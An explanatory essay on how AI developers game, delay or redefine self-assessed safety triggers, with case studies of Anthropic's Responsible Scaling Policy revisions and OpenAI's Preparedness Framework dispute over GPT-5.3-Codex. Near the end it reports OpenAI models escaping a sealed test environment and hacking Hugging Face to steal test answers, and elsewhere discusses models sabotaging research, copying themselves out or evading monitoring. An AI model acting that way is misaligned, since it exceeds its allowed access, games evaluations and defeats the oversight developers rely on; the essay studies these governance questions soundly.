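# How AI developers can game, delay or redefine the safety triggers they assess themselves

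## Safety triggers that developers assess for themselves

A safety trigger is a stated condition that, once met, obliges an AI developer to take safety measures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other developers of advanced AI models have published such triggers. In each, the developer names an ability that its models do not yet have and promises to take stated measures when a model acquires it. Usually the same developer runs the tests and declares the result, which makes the trigger self-assessed.

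The simplest safety trigger is an if-then sentence. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example that if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it. The "if" half contains the threshold, which is the level of capability, risk or speed of progress at which the trigger fires, and the "then" half is the required response. If the protections are not ready, the developer must also delay release, or even further development, until they are. This delay is most of the burden that the commitment places on the developer.

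Developers cannot directly measure whether a model can "walk a novice through" making a weapon. Nobody can run the experiment that would test it, which would give untrained people a laboratory and the model, give a control group the laboratory alone, and see who produces a weapon. Developers instead use approximations, sometimes laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in organism, but more often (as of 2024, at least) written chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the threshold, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it, so somebody has to judge whether it has.

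The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that a model may seem to lack an ability but show it after different prompting, extra training or access to tools. A half-hearted test therefore gives a low score, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the model lacks the ability or the testers made too little effort.

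### How a safety framework fits together

Developers collect their triggers in a safety framework, a published document of thresholds and responses. The idea comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed five components: limits (which observations would indicate that it is unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability included assurance that a developer would not change its policy in a rushed or opaque way.

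Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), into effect on 19 September 2023, with advice from METR (Anthropic, 2023). The RSP has all the components of such a framework.

The thresholds were AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level 2. A model would count as level 3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks that tested whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

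Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the test threshold at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level that worried it. A model just below the threshold can grow at most fourfold before the next test, which is less than the sixfold margin, so the next test should identify it before it reaches that level.

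A Responsible Scaling Officer had to report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing the board. Level 3 required security strong enough to keep most thieves from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and many hours of testing in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Training would pause until the security was in place. The board had to approve any amendment, after consultation with the trust, and the change had to appear in the public document before it took effect.

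If a test fired and the protections were not ready, Anthropic's response procedure was to pause training and then work out whether the test had been "overly conservative". If it decided so, it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. This step, which mattered a good deal later, seems reasonable because the tests are designed to fire early. But that design also lets a developer argue that nearly any alarm came too soon, and the company that has just paused training its best model also decides whether the pause was necessary.

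OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, among them Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to define the risks it considered intolerable. In extreme cases, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk below its threshold.

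Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and a company that changes its approach will publish the change and its reasons. The commitments are voluntary, and they leave each company to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking it.

Twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the number had not changed when METR updated the survey that December. Nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve let the developer revise the framework. Yet GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these documents as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

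### Triggers for AI that does AI research

Most thresholds concern what a malicious person could do with a model, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Another common one in METR's survey, the AI R&D threshold, concerns AI that automates the research which produces better AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 2026, justifies this threshold by arguing that faster AI research alone could bring on every other danger in its table very quickly. It adds that by then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment itself, and may be able to tamper with the evidence.

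Such a threshold can measure the pace of AI capability progress instead of a model's skill. The acceleration factor is the current pace divided by a baseline pace, so a factor of 2 means that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline pace. Anthropic counts a doubling as one of two ways a model can reach its AI R&D threshold.

METR suggested in 2023 that automated AI research might warrant an indefinite pause, because adequate protections could depend on advances in basic science that nobody can schedule. A milder response would be to shift research labour towards safety. Once AI models do much of a company's research, much of its research labour is computing power running copies of a model, which the company can reassign far faster than it can retrain people. For example, a trigger could require the company to move forty per cent of the computing power that runs its AI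 researchers from making models more capable to making them safe when the acceleration factor reaches 2.

A developer has less reason to dodge a trigger that shifts its work to safety research than one that stops its work entirely. But plenty of research makes a model both safer and more useful, and the developer would decide whether to label it as safety research.

There is some evidence, though not much, that triggers can move labour. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to prepare for ASL-3, the set of stronger security and misuse protections that the company first applied in May 2025. (Red-teamers attack a system to find its faults, and interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model.) Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) also planned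 for staff to work on the missing safety measures during any pause. The 2026 version comes a little closer to a labour trigger. In it, Anthropic commits to "resource and complete" ambitious security research projects at the AI R&D threshold, but doesn't specify what share of staff or computing power they would get.

### Six places where a trigger can give way

Drift is the loosening of a trigger over time, and it can happen in six places. To illustrate them, suppose a company's framework says, "If a new model solves half of our expert virology problems, we will not release it until outside specialists have spent 100 hours trying to get dangerous help from it and failed."

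| Where the trigger gives way | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A month after a model solves 55 per cent of the problems, the company raises the line to 70. |
| Measurement | Testers allow the model one try per problem and no search tool, and it scores 45. |
| Timing | The company releases the model in March and runs the test in April. |
| Models covered | The company calls its new model an upgrade of an old one, and the rule applies only to new models. |
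| Required response | The company's own staff take the place of the outside specialists and stop after ten hours. |
| Publication | The company announces that the model "remained below our threshold" and leaves out the score. |

Some of these are much easier to spot than others. Anyone who kept the old document can see that a number has changed from 50 to 70. Outsiders can't detect a thin test unless the system card, the report published with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards, gives the number of tries and the tools used. Publication matters more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests, because outsiders rely on it to notice the other five.

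Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sorts real cases differently, by whether the developer evaded, ignored or changed the rules. Gallagher considers changing them the most important, because a developer that openly rewrites its rule and then follows the new version has broken no rule, and current law doesn't address this. The same one of the six places can fall under more than one of these categories. For example, a company can reduce the range of models its framework covers by amending the framework or by reinterpreting the existing wording on the day of a release.

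### Why the pressure runs towards loosening

A developer that assesses its own model has a financial stake in the result. If the trigger fires, the developer has to pay for safeguards and may lose months of sales. If it doesn't fire, the developer avoids both, and any harm falls mostly on other people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* argued that phrases like "substantially increase" in the earliest frameworks left room for interpretation, and that because safeguards are expensive, a developer that doesn't care about the spirit of its policy has a reason to exploit that room. The incentive can also sway a developer acting in good faith. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has described from the inside the pressure on the company's judgements.

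Competition makes the problem worse. METR foresaw in 2023 that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. It proposed an openly declared exception that would let a developer continue building if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic treats the same problem as a reason not to bind itself alone. It argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but any company in a race can make it at any time, so it matters who judges whether the conditions for it hold.

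Economists would expect trouble here from Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop measuring well once people are rewarded or penalised by it. When the score has no consequences, a researcher who gives the virology problems to a model just wants to know how good it is. Once 51 per cent blocks a release and 49 per cent does not, every small choice about prompts, tries and marking can affect the release, and picking among several honest runs is enough to shift the score. In the usual examples of the law people push a number up, but here the developer gains from a low score on a model it has spent heavily to make as able as possible.

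More precise thresholds help only partly, because they leave less room for generous readings but give developers an exact number to target. The Federation of American Scientists wanted numerical thresholds wherever possible, but worried that developers would tick boxes that soon go out of date instead of judging whether a model is dangerous.

There was still a fair case for starting with self-assessment. The companies knew their systems best, as Gallagher concedes, and ordinary regulation could not keep up. METR and the Carnegie primer both presented voluntary frameworks as practice for binding rules, and both expected them to be insufficient alone. Developers are also sometimes willing to delay releases for safety. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026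 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. Companies can resist the steady incentive to do otherwise, but how often they do is an empirical question.

### Telling a correction from drift

A developer can revise its thresholds without gaming them. The people who wrote the first ones were guessing and said so. In 2023 Anthropic called its description of level 4 "an early guess", said its ideas about the higher levels would probably look little like the final version, and compared the work to building an aeroplane while flying it. The Carnegie Endowment primer warned that many tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A developer that never revised such rules would keep enforcing its early mistakes, some too strict and some too lax. Frequent revision is also normal. Anthropic, for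 example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

Four questions help to tell a correction from drift.

A change that tightens a trigger, rather than loosening it, gives little reason for suspicion because it burdens the developer. Many revisions do both, so each clause needs to be checked separately. Anthropic makes this feasible by keeping earlier versions of its rules on its website alongside marked-up comparisons.

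A change to a threshold is more suspicious when the developer's models are close to reaching it. Moving the threshold saves the developer nothing if no model is near it, but may save a lot of money if a finished model is waiting for release. Closeness doesn't prove bad faith, because developers learn most about a threshold when their models approach it, and honest corrections will often come at suspicious moments. Outsiders should, however, expect a more thorough explanation for a change made at such a moment.

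Advance notice of a change gives critics time to object while the decision is still open, whereas an explanation published with the released model comes too late for that. The Seoul signatories committed to giving the public their reasons, and the first RSP required changes to its text to be published before the new practice began.

A board's approval of a developer's self-assessment is worth having, but the board is responsible for the company and its revenue. Agreement is more useful from an outside reviewer, an organisation independent of the developer that examines its evidence and publishes a judgement. The reviewer must also have nothing to lose by disagreeing.

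The invented company's move from 50 per cent to 70 changes a single number in the document, whether or not the move is justified. It would be a correction if the company made it when its best model scored 20, explained beforehand that students with a textbook could solve half the problems, and had a panel of outside virologists confirm this. It would be harder to justify if the company made it in a footnote a month after a model scored 55, on the word of its own staff.

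## Anthropic's late tests and narrowed security standard, 2024–2025

Anthropic published a second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 15 October 2024, thirteen months after the first took effect, along with a review of how well it had followed the first. Anthropic listed four shortfalls and judged that all had posed minimal risk.

The smallest issue was that the latest round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic explained that its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation.

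The elicitation also had gaps, which matter more. Some tests lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, which takes several attempts and keeps the best one. Both are basic techniques, and in the first RSP Anthropic had promised to test with close to its best. Leaving them out tends to lower a model's score. For example, a model with a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but it had recorded the gaps in an internal report, so outsiders could not check that judgement.

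In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the company had also not designed its tests to establish the promised sixfold margin. If the true margin there was only threefold, a model just under the test threshold could pass the worrying level before the next test, due only after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic replied that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, which it considered safe enough while abilities were improving fairly smoothly.

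The last shortfall concerned tests of whether a model could survive and copy itself. The first RSP listed five tasks for this, including writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. Anthropic switched to other tasks without amending the policy. It argued that the new tasks were better and that the policy was ambiguous about whether the switch needed an amendment. The original text partly supports this argument, because Anthropic had called the five tasks placeholders and expected them to change substantially. But Anthropic had also promised to record any update in the document before acting on it.

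### Longer intervals and fewer fixed tests

Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and build "more flexibility" into its policy, and version 2.0 was much more flexible.

Anthropic doubled the testing interval to six months and kept the rule that a fourfold rise in effective compute also requires a full assessment. Its changelog said the three-month deadline had pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. That is plausible, and a hurried test with poor elicitation can be worse than a late one. But Anthropic extended the deadline by three months after missing it by only three days. It also promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that this was weaker than the original policy and that Anthropic should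 have committed to a full assessment at least every six months.

In the second change, Anthropic replaced prespecified tests, such as the five autonomy tasks, with an affirmative case, a written argument that a model is far enough below each threshold. Its staff have to map the likely routes to harm, show that the model lacks the necessary skills even when testers work as hard as a realistic attacker would, and forecast how much results will improve before the next round. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the argument succeeds. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests may miss new dangers or trigger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

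This change partly tightened the policy, because Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless it can make the case that it hasn't, even if no test shows that it has. But outsiders lost the fixed criterion they could check under the first RSP, which was whether a model had passed half the tasks. Under the second, they can only ask whether two executives found an argument convincing.

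The new policy also dropped the sixfold margin and the figure of one per cent of training compute for elicitation. Anthropic promised instead to match the effort it expected of attackers and to make informal estimates of future progress. It said the science of testing was too immature for a precise margin, which may well be right. But the policy kept the fourfold testing interval, which the sixfold margin had made safe. As a partial substitute, the Responsible Scaling Officer may allow less than a fourfold increase between tests when a model is only just below a threshold.

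In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped treating autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself, as a trigger for ASL-3. It became a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic tests the model further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards. This required response is much weaker than before. Under version 2.2, Anthropic will "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reaches the checkpoint. Anthropic explained that it had picked the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer believed that this level of ability called for ASL-3. Version 2.0 also added a separate threshold for automated AI research.

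### The insider footnote, May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 seven months later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stayed below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it had improved on related tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing that model, the company decided to give its next top model the stronger protections whether or not it had established that the model needed them.

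Until 14 May 2025, a footnote specified how far the ASL-3 security standard covered theft of model weights by Anthropic's own staff. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service.

On 14 May version 2.2 took effect with a new footnote. Anthropic now promised to guard against "basic" insiders, meaning people without even temporary access to "systems that process model weights". It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to those systems or can request it for a limited time.

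On a natural reading, the old footnote would cover an engineer who works on the servers that run Claude and copies the weights to sell them, since no state is involved, but the new one would not. The standard still covers an accountant who tries the same thing without access to those servers.

On 22 May, eight days after the amendment, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3. *Activating ASL3 protections*, the announcement, describes more than 100 security controls and lists better "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats" as work still to do. It does not mention that the standard had covered more of those threats until the week before. The accompanying technical report cites version 2.2 and lists sophisticated insiders as out of scope, but also does not mention that the exclusion was new.

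The following day, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work.

Anthropic did not say how many employees the change affected or which systems "process model weights". Greenblatt guessed that the phrase covers any way of working with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, in which case a large share of the technical staff could count as sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote of a "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Both could be right, because many people may have some access to the weights while few have the means to get them out.

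Anthropic reported that anyone who needs access to the weights, including those employees, must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the access then expires. It had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, which makes such large files harder to smuggle out. These controls would hinder a dishonest engineer, but under the new footnote Anthropic no longer had to show that they would stop one.

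### Was the change minor?

Anthropic called version 2.2 a "minor revision" and gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model. Anthropic considered theft a less likely route to this than a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past safeguards. It thought that a few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. The main danger it foresaw at the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

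Greenblatt had some sympathy with the argument about weapons, but pointed out that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely. One dishonest employee would be enough, so the small number of potential thieves is only modestly reassuring. He disagreed more sharply about AI research. A model able to do a junior researcher's work could speed up a less careful developer that obtained it, and ASL-3 security would also have to suffice for every stronger model below the next threshold.

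Greenblatt also doubted that a company could exclude insiders from its security standard and still claim to be well protected against criminal gangs, since outside attackers often break in through an employee's account. Employees are also well placed to judge security, because they can consider how they would steal the weights themselves. If the standard doesn't cover them, they have less ground for complaint when they conclude that they could do it easily.

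The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one. Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 once the company concludes that it can't rule out a model's need for it, as it did for Opus 4. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May, with safeguards that met only the later standard, it may have been in breach of its own policy until the amendment. Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic might instead have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or might have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after the amendment. Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives the date of that conclusion, so outsiders can't settle the question.

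Greenblatt did not think that somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous in itself, and rated most other companies' policies as worse. One reply to the post made a fair case for late changes in general, arguing that a developer understands a risk better as it gets closer and may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt answered that safety policies are useful largely because outsiders can criticise them in advance, which they cannot do if the developer weakens a policy just as it comes into force.

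The footnote became an issue again in November 2025, when the LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that a model's weights are no safer than the cloud companies that store them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post's author doubted that it could withstand one working inside its own cloud provider. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the May amendment dealt with the concern. From this short reply, the author inferred that Anthropic counted staff at cloud providers as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders. If that guess is correct, the exclusion covers people whom Anthropic neither hires nor supervises. In version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, Anthropic listed protection against malicious insiders with the highest access as a recommendation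 for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

### Disclosed, but not announced

The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic published the new footnote on its policy updates page with a marked-up comparison, and Greenblatt thanked the company for keeping that page. But far more people read a launch announcement than a changelog, and Anthropic's less flattering changes tended to appear only in the changelog.

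Anthropic had handled the October 2024 review similarly. Its news post, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), mentioned the three-day delay, the changed tasks and the weak elicitation, though it described the weak elicitation more gently, as a chance that the company could have got "slightly better model performance". The post did not mention the missing sixfold margin, which readers could find only by following a link to the updates page.

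Anthropic dropped another commitment with even less notice. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including the warning tests for it, before training any model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic explained in the changelog for version 2.1 that it had removed this promise as an unnecessary complication, but it mentioned only the looser replacement in its summary on the updates page. Lovely (2025) reported the omission in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the day Opus 4 came out. Anthropic responded, correctly, that its current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4, but as Lovely noted, the detailed warning tests were still missing.

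| Change or shortfall | Where Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Tests three days late | News post and updates page, October 2024 |
| Sixfold margin not established in one domain | Updates page, October 2024 |
| Promise to define ASL-4 early, with warning tests, dropped | Changelog inside the policy, March 2025 |
| Sophisticated insiders excluded | Updates page and changelog, May 2025 |

### Correction or drift?

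The October 2024 revision looks better than the May 2025 one on the four questions from the opening section. The May revision only loosened the policy. The October revision loosened the testing interval, the safety margin and the replication trigger, but it also moved the burden of proof onto Anthropic and added a threshold.

The models were also much closer to the threshold in May. In October, Anthropic reported that its tests still showed its models well below every threshold, although weak elicitation makes that finding less certain. In May, it had a model ready for release that it couldn't show was below the threshold, and it narrowed the security standard that the model was about to need.

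Anthropic held no public comment period for either change. Version 2.0 took effect the day Anthropic announced it, but critics had seven months to argue about it before the company first applied ASL-3. They had eight days to notice the new insider footnote before the release, and Greenblatt objected the day after the release.

There is little evidence of independent agreement in either case. Anthropic's rules required the board to approve both revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a spokesperson told Lovely this process showed that the company could not rewrite its policy at will. But Anthropic had carried out the 2024 compliance review itself. The company says outside auditors examined an early design of its ASL-3 security controls and suggested improvements, though it did not report asking them whether the standard could safely leave out sophisticated insiders.

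## OpenAI's revised framework and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic narrowed its security standard by amending the text eight days before a release. In February 2026, OpenAI instead left the text of its Preparedness Framework unchanged and explained what it had meant. OpenAI had published this second version of the framework on 15 April 2025, loosening some triggers and tightening others.

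### The April 2025 revision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its major releases for a short list of dangers called tracked categories. To be listed, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity on the list, made AI self-improvement a category of its own, and removed persuasion.

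In the first version, a model would have reached the top level for persuasion if it could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI said in the revision that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and that it would rely instead on banning political campaigning and lobbying with its products and on investigating misuse after release. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that other experts were split. One unnamed safety researcher thought the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and much vaguer than a chemical attack. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies dropping risks just as their systems get close to them.

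The criteria don't settle this, because OpenAI introduced them in the same document that removed the category. OpenAI has since included manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, but without any thresholds. It calls its approach there "exploratory".

A footnote in the 2025 framework covers fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a developer trains further for a narrower purpose. If the original model was below the danger threshold, its fine-tuned versions "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe they are significantly more capable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of such models and wrote that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was happy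 overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

Adler's objection seems right to me in one respect that matters for self-assessment.

A model fine-tuned on virology papers could gain the skill that the original model lacked, and a company that skips the tests may never have a reason to suspect it.

OpenAI also cut its four risk levels to two. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

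Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above "medium" risk. That rating was for a model with its safeguards in place, whereas OpenAI now rates the model's underlying ability and judges the safeguards separately. A dangerous model with good safeguards could have passed under either version, so the new rule is less of a retreat than it sounds. The bigger change is that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, now judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, instead of relying on a score.

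One definition of the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is unusually exact. A model meets it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only safeguard listed for High is stronger security.

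### The clause about rivals

OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment". It must keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and offer evidence that they are.

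Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competition rather than safety governs the company's decisions.

There is a reasonable case for the clause. If anyone can already download an unguarded model that helps with cyberattacks, strict limits on an equally able OpenAI model prevent few attacks. But OpenAI makes all of these findings itself, and it can easily be more protective than a rival with no safeguards.

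Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses any release, it considers the "baseline risk" from similar models that other companies have already put out. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this step publicly.

### The first model at High in cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. It solved 12 of 15 scenarios in the most realistic test, which simulates attacks on whole computer networks, while its predecessor solved 8. OpenAI thought these results did not prove that the model had reached the High level, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. Mowshowitz praised this decision in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex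 Is Also Good At Coding*.

The framework's safeguards for High cyber ability include this line: "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions. The line concerns the danger that a model widely used by OpenAI's own staff might, for example, sabotage research or copy itself out of the company.

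OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only by reviewing activity afterwards. It conceded in the system card that such monitoring was not adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. A few paragraphs later, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack without a person directing them.

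### Two readings of one table row

The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the same row of the framework, but in the column that describes the risk. There, OpenAI warns that a model with long-range autonomy that could get around its monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) might undermine the company's control of every other risk. The next column, which requires safeguards, does not include that condition.

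| | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for the safeguards | High cyber ability and large-scale internal use | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| Purpose of the "in conjunction with" sentence | Explains the danger | Limits when the safeguards apply |
| Consequence for GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards due | Safeguards not due |

The layout favours the critics, because the other safeguards in that cell apply at High without any mention of autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI also plans to require a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with High ability in any category, so the cybersecurity line adds little on OpenAI's reading. In OpenAI's favour, the only danger from misalignment described in that row involves autonomy, and a model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to escape.

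The choice of reading matters less than it first appears, because even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. In an appendix, OpenAI lists testing that shows a model cannot act autonomously as one way to satisfy the misalignment standard. OpenAI could not show this for GPT-5.3-Codex because it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

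The dispute is therefore over who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason to apply safeguards, but doubt about its autonomy as a reason not to. Mowshowitz argued that if OpenAI cannot rule out High autonomy, it should act as though the model has it, as it did with hacking.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The model scored 77 per cent on TerminalBench, up from 64 for its predecessor, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still finding new results after tens of hours of work. But the security company Irregular found that it solved none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios and often gave up or asked for hints in other tests. OpenAI had reason to doubt that the model could run a long attack alone, but these results are far from showing that it couldn't.

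### The allegation and the reply

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and thereby violating SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

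Adler looked into the case and found OpenAI's explanations unconvincing. Both he and Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was unambiguous, and Mowshowitz believed that OpenAI had violated its framework. But Mowshowitz also thought it awkward that the complaint punishes OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it. Critics would have had much less basis for a complaint against a developer with a vaguer framework or a less candid system card.

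OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests. It added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

No authority is known to have ruled on the dispute. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such questions before a model ships.

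OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning all along, in which case its note corrected bad drafting, but outsiders cannot check this. They first learned of the intended meaning when the model came out, so they had even less notice than the eight days Anthropic's critics had in May 2025.

### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that the models worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

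The breach doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, since the later models were more capable. But it suggests that OpenAI's own extra condition had been met by July, and that both readings of the disputed line therefore led to the same requirement. Yet in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

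Several experts thought that the models in the breach had also reached Critical. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether they had, it did not answer directly. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model that was not involved in the breach.

OpenAI then slowed down at considerable expense. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time that OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The new monitoring alone uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as what it monitors. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes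 declare that it has crossed its own most expensive threshold.

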